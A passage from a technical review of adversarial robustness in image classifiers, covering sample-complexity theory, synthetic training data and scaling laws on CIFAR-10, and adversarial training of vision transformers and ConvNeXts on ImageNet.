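The linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of θ · x. Each weight in θ is the correct value from μ plus an error of typical size σ/√n. With n = n₀ and many dimensions, these errors are much larger than the correct values.

The errors mostly cancel on an unaltered input because each one multiplies a different random value. The correct parts all push the score in the same direction, so the classifier is right well over half the time.

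An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. By moving every input value by ε against the sign of its weight, the attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a correctly classified input, the useful part of the score is about d. When the errors dominate, the attack removes roughly ε × d × σ/√n from it, leaving out a constant close to 1. The classifier therefore resists the attack only if σ/√n is smaller than about 1/ε, which means

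$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = n_0 \cdot \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. If n is below this value divided by 8 log d, every method produces a classifier with a robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is almost as bad as guessing. For a fixed n₀ and ε, quadrupling the number of dimensions doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, but n₀ examples are still enough for clean accuracy.

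The model also explains why predicted labels work. An imperfect classifier gives some examples the wrong sign, which shrinks the correct part of the average but keeps its direction. The random errors still average out as the number of examples grows. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training needs only a constant factor more examples than training with true labels, although the constant in their proof is 288, compared with 4 for the labelled case.

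They also considered the case where only a fraction α of the unlabelled data is relevant. The number of relevant examples needed then grows by a factor of 1/α. If half the images are irrelevant, the method needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many images in total. This is consistent with results staying flat when the second half-million images were added.

Photographs do not follow this model, and it cannot predict how many images CIFAR-10 needs. According to Carmon and colleagues, it was the only known formal example of such a gap between clean and robust learning. It mainly shows that small errors spread over many input values can be harmless on clean data but still greatly help an attacker.

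### Augmented and generated images

Altering existing images is a less compute-intensive way to get more varied training images. In initial experiments, cutout and mixup did no better than early stopping, and RandAugment, which applies random combinations of image operations, lowered the baseline of Gowal, Qin and colleagues from 50.80% to 47.37%.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation helps when combined with weight averaging. Methods that assemble an image from pieces of others worked best. Their best network reached 60.07% robust accuracy without external data, 2.93 points above the previous record. An earlier version, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), reached 64.20% by combining augmentation with generated images.

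*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) raised this to 66.10%. They trained their generative models only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the method used no external data. The result was still slightly above the 65.88% that Gowal, Qin and colleagues had reached with real additional images.

A generator trained only on the classifier's own training images can still improve robustness, probably because it supplies many different images between and around the originals, so the classifier can't fit each attacked image as closely. Even unrealistic images, drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, improved robustness. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting rather than from more information about what the classes look like.

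All three 2021 papers measure their gains from 57.14%, the score under Gowal, Qin and colleagues' combined test of the WideResNet-70-16 they trained without additional images. If the new networks were the same size, which seems likely, augmentation with weight averaging added 2.9 points, and the best use of generated images added 9.0 points in total.

Wang and colleagues then used better diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Their WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35%, compared with the 62.80% that Gowal, Qin and colleagues had reached on a network of that size with real additional images. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images.

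Part of that last gain is due to computation, because the large network trained for 2,000 epochs, ten times the standard length in the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 alone. More epochs would not have helped the earlier networks, because robust accuracy fell when training increased from 200 to 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, and it fell after 400 epochs with 500,000 additional images. Large synthetic datasets made long training useful, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the computation.

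### Matched pairs

Each row below compares two training methods on the same network. The figures from Gowal, Qin and colleagues use their combined attack, and the others use AutoAttack.

| Network | Change in training | Before | After | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | original loss to TRADES, weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.2 | Pang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-34-10 | original loss to TRADES, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 | Pang and colleagues |
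| WideResNet-34-20 | original loss to TRADES, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.26% | 54.22% | 1.0 | Pang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | original loss to TRADES | 50.80% | 51.91% | 1.1 | Gowal, Qin and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | original loss to TRADES | 48.45% | 51.79% | 3.3 | Peng and colleagues |
| WideResNet-34-10 | weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 46.43% | 52.19% | 5.8 | Pang and colleagues |
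| WideResNet-28-10 | weight averaging | 50.80% | 52.21% | 1.4 | Gowal, Qin and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | weight averaging | 44.33% | 50.49% | 6.2 | Pan and Yao |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real images, original loss | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 | Gowal, Qin and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real images, TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.5 | Gowal, Qin and colleagues |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million to 50 million synthetic images, longer training | 65.02% | 70.69% | 5.7 | Peng and colleagues |

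The largest gain from TRADES, 3.3 points, is over a weak baseline of 48.45%. Gowal, Qin and colleagues measured 50.80% for the same network and loss. The six-point gain from weight averaging on ResNet-18 probably also starts from a weak baseline, because Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% on a ResNet-18 without averaging. That comparison is less certain because Pan and Yao do not state their perturbation bound.

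Several well-known gains are missing from the table because more than the training method changed:

- The 9.6 points in the TRADES paper come from networks of the same design, but their training length and attack also differed, and the test was PGD-20.
- The record of 57.20% in 2020 was 3.5 points above the previous best, a WideResNet-34-20 with 53.74%. It used a WideResNet-70-16 and SiLU. A WideResNet-34-20 with the new recipe reached 56.86%, so the extra size accounts for only about 0.3 points, but this pair still changes the activation function.
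- With additional images, the same recipe raised WideResNet-28-10 from the 59.53% of Carmon and colleagues to 62.80%. The activation function changed here too.

Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark is the best-controlled recent comparison. On a ResNet-18, the best single-step methods were nearly as robust as PGD with weight averaging and took around 40% as long to train.

MeanSparse has the highest recent scores on large networks. But its variant of WideResNet-70-16 has 68.94% accuracy under an adapted attack, which is lower than the 70.69% that Wang and colleagues' network has under AutoAttack, so it isn't yet clear that MeanSparse makes a network of this size more robust.

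## How robustness grows with compute, and how to divide it between network and data

Deciding whether the network or the training method deserves more compute requires experiments that vary both. Two studies of CIFAR-10 varied several factors at once. A 2023 study varied the network, the training method and the data, and found that robust accuracy rose very slowly with compute. A 2024 study varied the network and the amount and quality of the data, and robust accuracy rose faster because the dataset grew along with the network. The 2024 study also concluded that the record holder at the time had used too large a network and too few images, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much compute went into training.

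### A grid of 320 training runs

Debenedetti and colleagues varied six settings:

- the network: WideResNet-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 or 70-16
- the loss: the original one or TRADES
- the number of attack steps: 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10
- the activation function: ReLU or GELU
- the schedule: 100 epochs without weight averaging, or 400 epochs with it
- the data: CIFAR-10 alone, or with one million synthetic images

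These options allow 320 combinations, and they trained 320 models. They then fitted a regression to predict a model's accuracy under AutoAttack from its settings, using gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They fitted it to 70% of the models and tested it on the other 30%, where its predictions were accurate. The most useful inputs were synthetic data, the loss and the number of weights.

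The balanced grid makes it easy to separate the effects of the settings, except for weight averaging and training length, which always changed together. But the ranking depends on the options in the grid. The largest network has only about seven times as many weights as the smallest, and a wider range would probably have made size look more important. The ranking also doesn't account for compute. Synthetic images did not lengthen a run and TRADES lengthened it only a little, while the largest network needs 7.4 times as much arithmetic as the smallest.

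The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference to robust accuracy when training used no synthetic images. Adding synthetic images made these choices matter less and network size matter more. A likely reason is that weight averaging mostly limits the damage from robust overfitting, and a million additional images already prevent much of that damage.

### What ten times the compute buys

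To relate accuracy to compute, Debenedetti and colleagues divided their runs into 19 ranges of training FLOPs and took the most robust model in each. They fitted a power law to these models:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase multiplies them by about nine.

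The exponent has only one significant digit, which makes long extrapolations imprecise. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute with an exponent of 0.010, but only about 30,000 times with 0.015, which is at the edge of what rounds to 0.01. The fit is also loose, accounting for 76% of the variation among the best models (R² = 0.76).

By 2023, Wang and colleagues had passed 70% with only about five times the compute of the largest runs in this grid, using 50 million synthetic images from a better generator. The power law therefore describes how robustness grows with compute within one family of recipes that uses at most one million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues note that models trained with synthetic data gained much more from extra compute than models trained without it.

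### A failed reproduction

The best of the 320 models reached 60.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, which was low for 2023. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* had reported 63.58% for a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES, weight averaging and a million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues included the same recipe in their grid and got only 59.92%.

They had written their training code from scratch on top of a general library of image models. They compared it with other researchers' released code and followed advice from someone who had reimplemented a related recipe, such as leaving batch normalisation's stored averages unchanged during the attack, but the gap remained. They suggest that the best methods may depend on fragile details of the training setup.

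The published accuracy is probably sound, because RobustBench lists two other WideResNet-70-16 models trained with a million synthetic images, at 63.35% and 64.25%. The missing points more likely come from a small difference in the code that nobody found.

Most new loss functions and network designs add 0.5 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, less than Debenedetti and colleagues lost by accident. That shortfall is about thirty times the standard deviation of 0.12 points that Wang and colleagues measured between repeated runs of one program, so repeating a run with new random seeds tests only a small part of what can go wrong. When a paper compares its new method with a number copied from an older paper, a lead of one or two points may come entirely from differences in the code. The comparison is much more convincing if the same program trained both networks.

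The shortfall may also have affected the exponent. If every model in the grid lost about the same number of points, the exponent would hardly change. If the unknown flaw hurt long runs of large networks most, the exponent of 0.01 is too low. Debenedetti and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals, because repeating the grid would have taken too much compute.

### A formula that includes image quality

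Bartoldson and colleagues kept the training method nearly fixed and varied the network, the number of images and their quality. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven versions of three generators. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. All the runs used ten-step TRADES and settings close to those of Wang and colleagues.

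They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and 0 would mean the statistics match. Their generators had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65.

Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

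The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network and shrinks as the network grows. The second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is a floor that remains however large both become. The FID changes the floor and the data term:

$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ϵ = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. (This ϵ is an exponent, not the bound on the attack.) For the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, the floor is 0.561 and B′ is 7.53. Worse images raise the floor and, because ζ is negative, shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove.

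A separate straight-line fit converts loss into accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

This is accuracy under PGD-40, usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Training FLOPs are about 7822ND for this recipe, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. Let K be the budget divided by 7822. Doubling the network then halves the number of images it can train on. Substituting D = K/N leaves a loss that depends only on N:

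$$L(N) = A N^{-\alpha} + B' K^{-\beta} N^{\beta} + E'$$

As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives the condition for the lowest loss:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Since α and β are almost equal, the best split makes the network term and the data term almost equal too. Solving for the two quantities gives

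$$N^{*} = G\,K^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^{*} = \frac{1}{G}\,K^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The number of weights in the network should grow as compute to the power 0.49, and the number of training images as compute to the power 0.51. With ten times the compute, the network should have 3.1 times as many weights and train on 3.2 times as many images.

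For example, Wang and colleagues' record run trained a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights, on 100 million images, counting repeats. This took 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The table compares the run's split of compute between network size and data with the best split for the same total, assuming both use images from the best generator.

| Split | Weights | Images | Network term | Data term | Predicted accuracy (PGD-40) |
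|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 70.8% |
| Best by the formula | 93 million | 287 million | 0.082 | 0.085 | 71.2% |

A network about a third of the size should therefore do slightly better, but the predicted gain in accuracy is only 0.4 points because the loss changes little near its minimum. The smaller network's main advantage is that it needs about a third of the arithmetic to classify each image after training.

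The best split also depends on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues made a simpler fit for each generator, using the lowest loss any network reached at each level of compute. With the worst images, the best network size grew with compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of images grew with compute to the power 0.27. With better images, which had an FID of 1.76, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43. Adding more poor images soon stops helping, so a researcher with no better ones should put a larger share of any additional compute into the network.

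### Smaller networks and more images

To test the recommendation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights, with the same compute as the earlier record. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier WideResNet-70-16. The 0.9-point gain is about twice what the formula predicts from the new split alone. The new run also used far more distinct synthetic images, of higher quality, which probably explains the rest.

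Their other efficiency claim is consistent with the formula. Under the fitted constants, the best split needs 23% less compute than the old split to reach the same loss, and in their runs they matched the old record with 20% fewer FLOPs.

They then trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct synthetic images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly seven times as many as for the earlier record. The formula alone would have given about 240 million weights for this budget, but the team had several fits with different predictions and chose network sizes between them.

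Most of these final runs mixed one original CIFAR-10 image with every seven synthetic ones. One run used only synthetic images, saw each of them once and still reached 71.7%. Training the classifier therefore no longer requires the original photographs, although the generators learned from them.

A researcher can also choose a network smaller than the best size and train it for longer. Halving the network raises the network term, and the formula implies that training on about 2.3 times as many images would bring the loss back down. Each image needs half the arithmetic, so total training compute rises by about 14% (Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about 10%). At the budget in the table above, the halved network would save enough compute in use to offset the additional 14% after classifying about 2.2 billion images.

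Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula without networks that had fewer than 100 million weights and had trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks did worse in that range than the formula predicts. Both the 93 million weights recommended above and the 79 million of WideResNet-82-8 fall in the omitted range. Including the omitted runs barely changed the constants, and WideResNet-82-8 did well in practice, so the advice seems safe at that size. But the predictions were too optimistic for the smallest network, which had 6 million weights.

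### The plateau near 90%

As N and D grow without limit, the loss approaches its floor. With perfect synthetic images (an FID of 0), the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% accuracy, hence the predicted plateau near 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, the floor is 0.561 and accuracy would level off at 83.7%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. They equate this to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. According to the fitted constants, the best network for that budget would have 2.8 trillion weights, train on 45 trillion images, and reach 88.7% accuracy.

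These figures lie far outside the measurements. The runs behind the fit used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 10³⁰ is almost ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest. Converting loss to accuracy is another extrapolation. By the formula, the lowest loss among the networks used for that straight line was about 0.73, and nobody knows whether the line continues to 0.48.

The choice of formula matters even more. Besides the main formula and the simpler fit, Bartoldson and colleagues tried a third version in which low-quality images stop helping sooner. They describe the conclusions of all three as similar, which is true near the measured range. The next table gives the three formulas' predictions for 10²⁵ FLOPs with images of FID 1.76, converted to accuracy with the same straight line.

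| Fit | Has a floor? | Predicted loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | no | 0.50 | 88% |
| Main formula | yes | 0.61 | 80% |
| Version with earlier saturation | yes | 0.63 | 79% |

The predictions already differ by about ten points at a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the headline estimate. A fit without a floor never levels off, so the plateau comes partly from the decision to include one. Including a floor is reasonable, since some attacked images may be impossible to classify, but these runs can't determine its height precisely. In the third version, the floor for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to 87%.

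The main formula is more useful for shorter extrapolations. It predicts gains of 3.0 points for the first tenfold increase in compute, 2.3 for the second and 1.7 for the third, starting from the earlier record's budget and using the best generator. The power law of Debenedetti and colleagues would give about 1.7 points for the first. Their lower figure makes sense because their dataset stayed the same size while compute increased.

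Image quality may matter more than compute. The formula predicts that reaching 80% accuracy would take roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs with images from the best generator, but only about 6 × 10²¹, or a thousandth as much, with perfect images. This estimate again relies on a part of the formula with little data behind it, because the two quality constants come from only four generators. For datasets of fewer than about two million images, the same constants imply that perfect images would give a higher loss than generated ones, which can't be right.

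### Can people classify the attacked images?

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what an image appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of their research group classified the attacked images, rating their confidence as low or high, and then classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, classified the attacked images too.

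On average, the three people identified 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 identified 44%. If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently added features of another animal or object to the picture. The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

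The benchmark assumes that changes within a bound of 8/255 preserve the label of a 32-by-32 image, and this is good evidence that they don't always do so. The evidence for the 90% figure is much weaker. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If that means percentage points, people misclassified about 11% of these images, or about 300, even without an attack. Nearly a third of the human errors would then come from images that were already hard to classify. Three colleagues who know the dataset and the purpose of the study are also a small and unusual sample.

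The images were also chosen to fool the network, and an attacker who could target people directly might fool them more often. Human accuracy isn't a strict limit for networks, because a network may detect traces of the original class that people can't see. The match between 90.46% and 89.8% could therefore be a coincidence, especially as another fit gives a plateau of 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest how invalid images could produce a floor. The weaker attack used in training can also make a picture of a horse look like a dog, while the program still trains the network to answer "horse". Removing such images from training might lower the floor, but their evidence for this is preliminary.

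Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take the opposite view of human vision, that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% probability. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident. For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. A set that spans almost every dimension comes very close to every other image, so a small change is enough to reach it.

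Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower, but even the most robust networks remained far from human perception. The two results are compatible, because a few percent of attacked test images may be ambiguous to people while networks also confidently label a vast number of images that people would see as noise. Removing the ambiguous images would make the benchmark fairer but would not align the networks' perception with that of humans.

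### The CIFAR-10 record in 2026

The 2024 network still held first place on RobustBench in April 2026. The table lists the top five entries then under the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Values in the last column are calculated from the main formula with an FID of 1.65, minus one point for the difference between PGD-40 and AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
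| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 72.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | – |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% | 70.2% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% | – |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% | 69.8% |

The models are ranked by their accuracy under the strongest known attack, as on RobustBench. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, the operation added after training, lowers that model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below that of the same network without MeanSparse. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and therefore names the MeanSparse version as the most robust.

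The top of the table has changed little since 2024. Bunzel counted 98 models in July 2026, none of them published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the WideResNet-94-16 first and Wang and colleagues' network fifth.

The formula's predictions are 0.9 to 1.4 points too low for the three networks it covers. This may be partly because all three trained on some original CIFAR-10 images, while the runs used to fit the formula had only synthetic ones. The formula is better at predicting differences between networks. It predicts a gain of 2.5 points from WideResNet-82-8 to WideResNet-94-16, and the actual gain was 2.1. The power law from the earlier study would have predicted 1.4. The larger run used about six times the compute of any run in the fit, so the comparison does test extrapolation, though over a much shorter range than the one to 10³⁰.

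Both studies trained only WideResNets. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and compares them with each other. That is 1.3 points above the leading WideResNet, but the model wasn't on the April 2026 leaderboard. It has 302 million weights and processed as many images as the WideResNet, 500 million counting repeats, but only 50 million of its synthetic images were distinct, and they came from a slightly worse generator. Judging by its training speed, the run took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a third more than the WideResNet's. By the formula, a WideResNet would gain only about 0.3 points from that much additional compute.

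The constants therefore probably don't carry over to other designs, although the advice to train for longer may. When Wu, Song and colleagues tripled the training length of a smaller transformer, its accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52%. Switching to the larger transformer instead, which takes about 3.3 times as long per step, raised accuracy to 72.17%. Longer training did slightly better for about the same compute, but the difference is only 0.35 points, and each result appears to come from a single run.

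## ImageNet, modern convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers and ConvNeXts, a modernised type of convolutional network, have replaced ResNets as the most robust networks on ImageNet. The two families score within a few points of each other when trained equally well. Web images and better training account for much of the rise in robust accuracy from 38% in 2022 to 71% in 2024. The results below use 224 by 224 images and an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

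### Two newer designs

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch by a matrix to get a list of numbers called a token. A 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each block of the network has two parts. The first, attention, updates every token with a weighted average over all the tokens, giving more weight to those that match it best. The second, a small fully connected network, processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input, as in a ResNet.

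The names of vision transformers indicate their size and patch width. ViT-B/16 is the "base" model, with 87 million weights and 16-pixel patches. ViT-S is smaller, while ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g are successively larger. DeiT-S is a ViT-S trained with a recipe that needs no images beyond ImageNet.

Like a ResNet, ConvNeXt uses convolutions and shrinks the image in stages. It borrows other features from transformers, such as a first layer that cuts the image into patches (here 4 by 4 pixels) and the smooth activation function GELU.

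### Larger images and the cost of an attack step

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A convolutional layer applies its weights at every position, so doubling the image's height and width quadruples the layer's computation in each attack step. A transformer's computation also roughly quadruples, because the number of tokens quadruples. Comparing every pair of tokens takes 16 times the computation, but these comparisons account for only about 4% of the total in a ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels.

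WideResNet-28-10 takes 10.5 GFLOPs per CIFAR-10 image and would take over 500 on a 224 by 224 image. ImageNet designs avoid this by shrinking the image early. ResNet-50 takes about 8 GFLOPs and ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt, takes about 9 (double the published figures, to count multiplications and additions separately). This is similar to what a WideResNet takes per CIFAR-10 image, but ImageNet has 26 times as many training images.

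Researchers also save computation by using only one to three attack steps on ImageNet. With the original loss, this takes 5 to 9 forward passes per image, compared with 23 for the ten steps common on CIFAR-10.

### Transformers and ResNets under matched training

Early comparisons suggested that transformers were naturally more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that some of these studies had compared a ResNet-50, with 25 million weights, to a ViT-B more than three times as large. They compared the ResNet-50 to DeiT-S instead, which has 22 million weights. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, DeiT-S reached a clean accuracy of 76.8%, against 76.9% for the ResNet-50.

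They then trained both networks on single-step attacks. At first, DeiT-S's accuracy fell to about 4% under a five-step attack. Its usual training includes heavy augmentation, such as blending images or pasting part of one onto another, and the augmented images became too hard to learn once they were also attacked. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs solved the problem.

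| Network | Training recipe | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | ResNet | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | ResNet | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | transformer, gradual augmentation | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | ResNet | 59.9% | 31.9% | not reported |

DeiT-S beat the standard ResNet-50 by nine points under AutoAttack, but replacing ReLU with GELU in the ResNet-50 eliminated the difference. The advantage came from GELU, which any convolutional network can use, rather than from attention.

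However, Bai and colleagues used a different optimiser and augmentation for each network because neither network worked well with the other's recipe. DeiT-S lost more than eight points under PGD-100 with the ResNet recipe, and the ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. The networks tied when each used the best recipe the team had found, which left open whether a better recipe could improve either one.

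### A lighter recipe for transformers

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found a much better recipe for transformers. Their main network was XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million weights that computes attention between channels instead of between tokens. With the usual transformer recipe and a single-step attack, it reached only 28.70% under AutoAttack. They made three changes:

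1. Increasing the attack's bound gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points.
2. Removing the heavy augmentation, and keeping only random crops, flips and colour changes, added 9.4 points.
3. Raising weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 added 3.0 points.

Together, these changes raised robust accuracy to 41.78% and slightly raised clean accuracy. The researchers think attacked images are already so hard to fit that heavy augmentation uses up capacity without helping the network generalise.

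They tried the same recipe on other designs, including PoolFormer-M12, which averages neighbouring tokens instead of using attention. The last two columns show clean accuracy after ordinary training.

| Network | Usual recipe, AutoAttack | Light recipe, AutoAttack | Usual recipe, ordinary | Light recipe, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 80.53% | 78.96% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% | 74.61% | 73.38% |
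| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | 44.44% | 79.87% | 77.70% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% | 76.84% | 75.74% |

(PoolFormer kept the lower weight decay because training was unstable with the higher one.)

The light recipe was better for adversarial training and worse for ordinary training in every case. A recipe tuned for clean accuracy can therefore make a design look unsuitable for adversarial training. Switching from the usual recipe to the light one moved XCiT-S12 from 6.8 points below the GELU ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues to 6.3 points above it, a change of 13.1 points.

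It is less clear how much of the remaining 6.3 points comes from the architecture, because the ResNet-50 was trained without the higher weight decay or the gradual increase in the bound. Comparisons between networks trained with the light recipe are cleaner. XCiT-S12 beat DeiT-S by 3.9 points, so the design of the attention matters. But ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with no attention, beat XCiT-S12 by 2.7 points and was the best small network trained with the recipe, which was meant to make transformers competitive.

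Preliminary tests on a subset of ImageNet would have given a misleading ranking of XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S. Using the usual recipe on 100 of the 1,000 classes, XCiT-S12 beat DeiT-S by 21 points under the first attack in AutoAttack. With the same recipe on the full dataset, XCiT-S12 was four points behind under all of AutoAttack. DeiT-S probably needs more images than the subset contains, since its clean accuracy on the subset was also 23 points lower than XCiT-S12's.

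Larger networks can also need a stronger training attack. When trained with a one-step attack, the 104-million-weight XCiT-L12 reached 43.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the 45.24% of the 46-million-weight XCiT-M12, although it was slightly ahead under PGD-10. Training XCiT-L12 with a two-step attack raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%.

### The convolutional stem and clean pre-training

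Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared ViTs and ConvNeXts while changing both the architecture and the training recipe. In the architecture, they changed the stem, the first part of the network, which turns pixels into tokens or channels. A patch stem divides the image into non-overlapping patches and multiplies each by a matrix in a single step. A convolutional stem reaches the same grid size through several convolutions with overlapping windows. In a ViT, four convolutional layers each halve the height and width, reducing them from 224 to 14. In a small ConvNeXt, two 3 by 3 layers reduce them from 224 to 56.

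The new stem adds little computation, raising ViT-S from 9.2 to 10.0 GFLOPs and ConvNeXt-T from 9.0 to 9.2.

Singh and colleagues also started adversarial training from the weights of a network already trained normally on ImageNet. These weights give no robustness, but training starts with a low clean loss. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after each change, with each row keeping the changes above it. All these runs used two attack steps.

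| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from a clean network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The training changes added 11.5 to 13.7 points, while the convolutional stem added about one point to the final ConvNeXt-T and four to the final ViT-S. When both models had convolutional stems, the gap between them shrank from 3.2 points to 1.4 as training improved.

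Heavy augmentation improved the ConvNeXts by about five points, although Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal had found that it made the same network collapse. Whether it helps seems to depend on the starting weights, since a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation also failed when Singh and colleagues trained it from random weights.

Clean pre-training adds little computation only if someone else has already done it. No published clean networks had the new stem, so Singh and colleagues took the other weights from the standard networks, gave the stem random weights and ran 100 more epochs of ordinary training. With 3 passes per image in each epoch, this took 300 passes per image, compared with 350 for 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training. The extra clean training may also account for part of the stem's apparent benefit.

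Using more attack steps improved accuracy only slightly. In 50-epoch runs of ConvNeXt-T with the new stem, going from one step to two raised accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5% but took 40% more computation. In 300-epoch runs, going from two steps to three added 0.7 points. In 250-epoch runs of the larger ConvNeXt-B, it added only 0.14 points.

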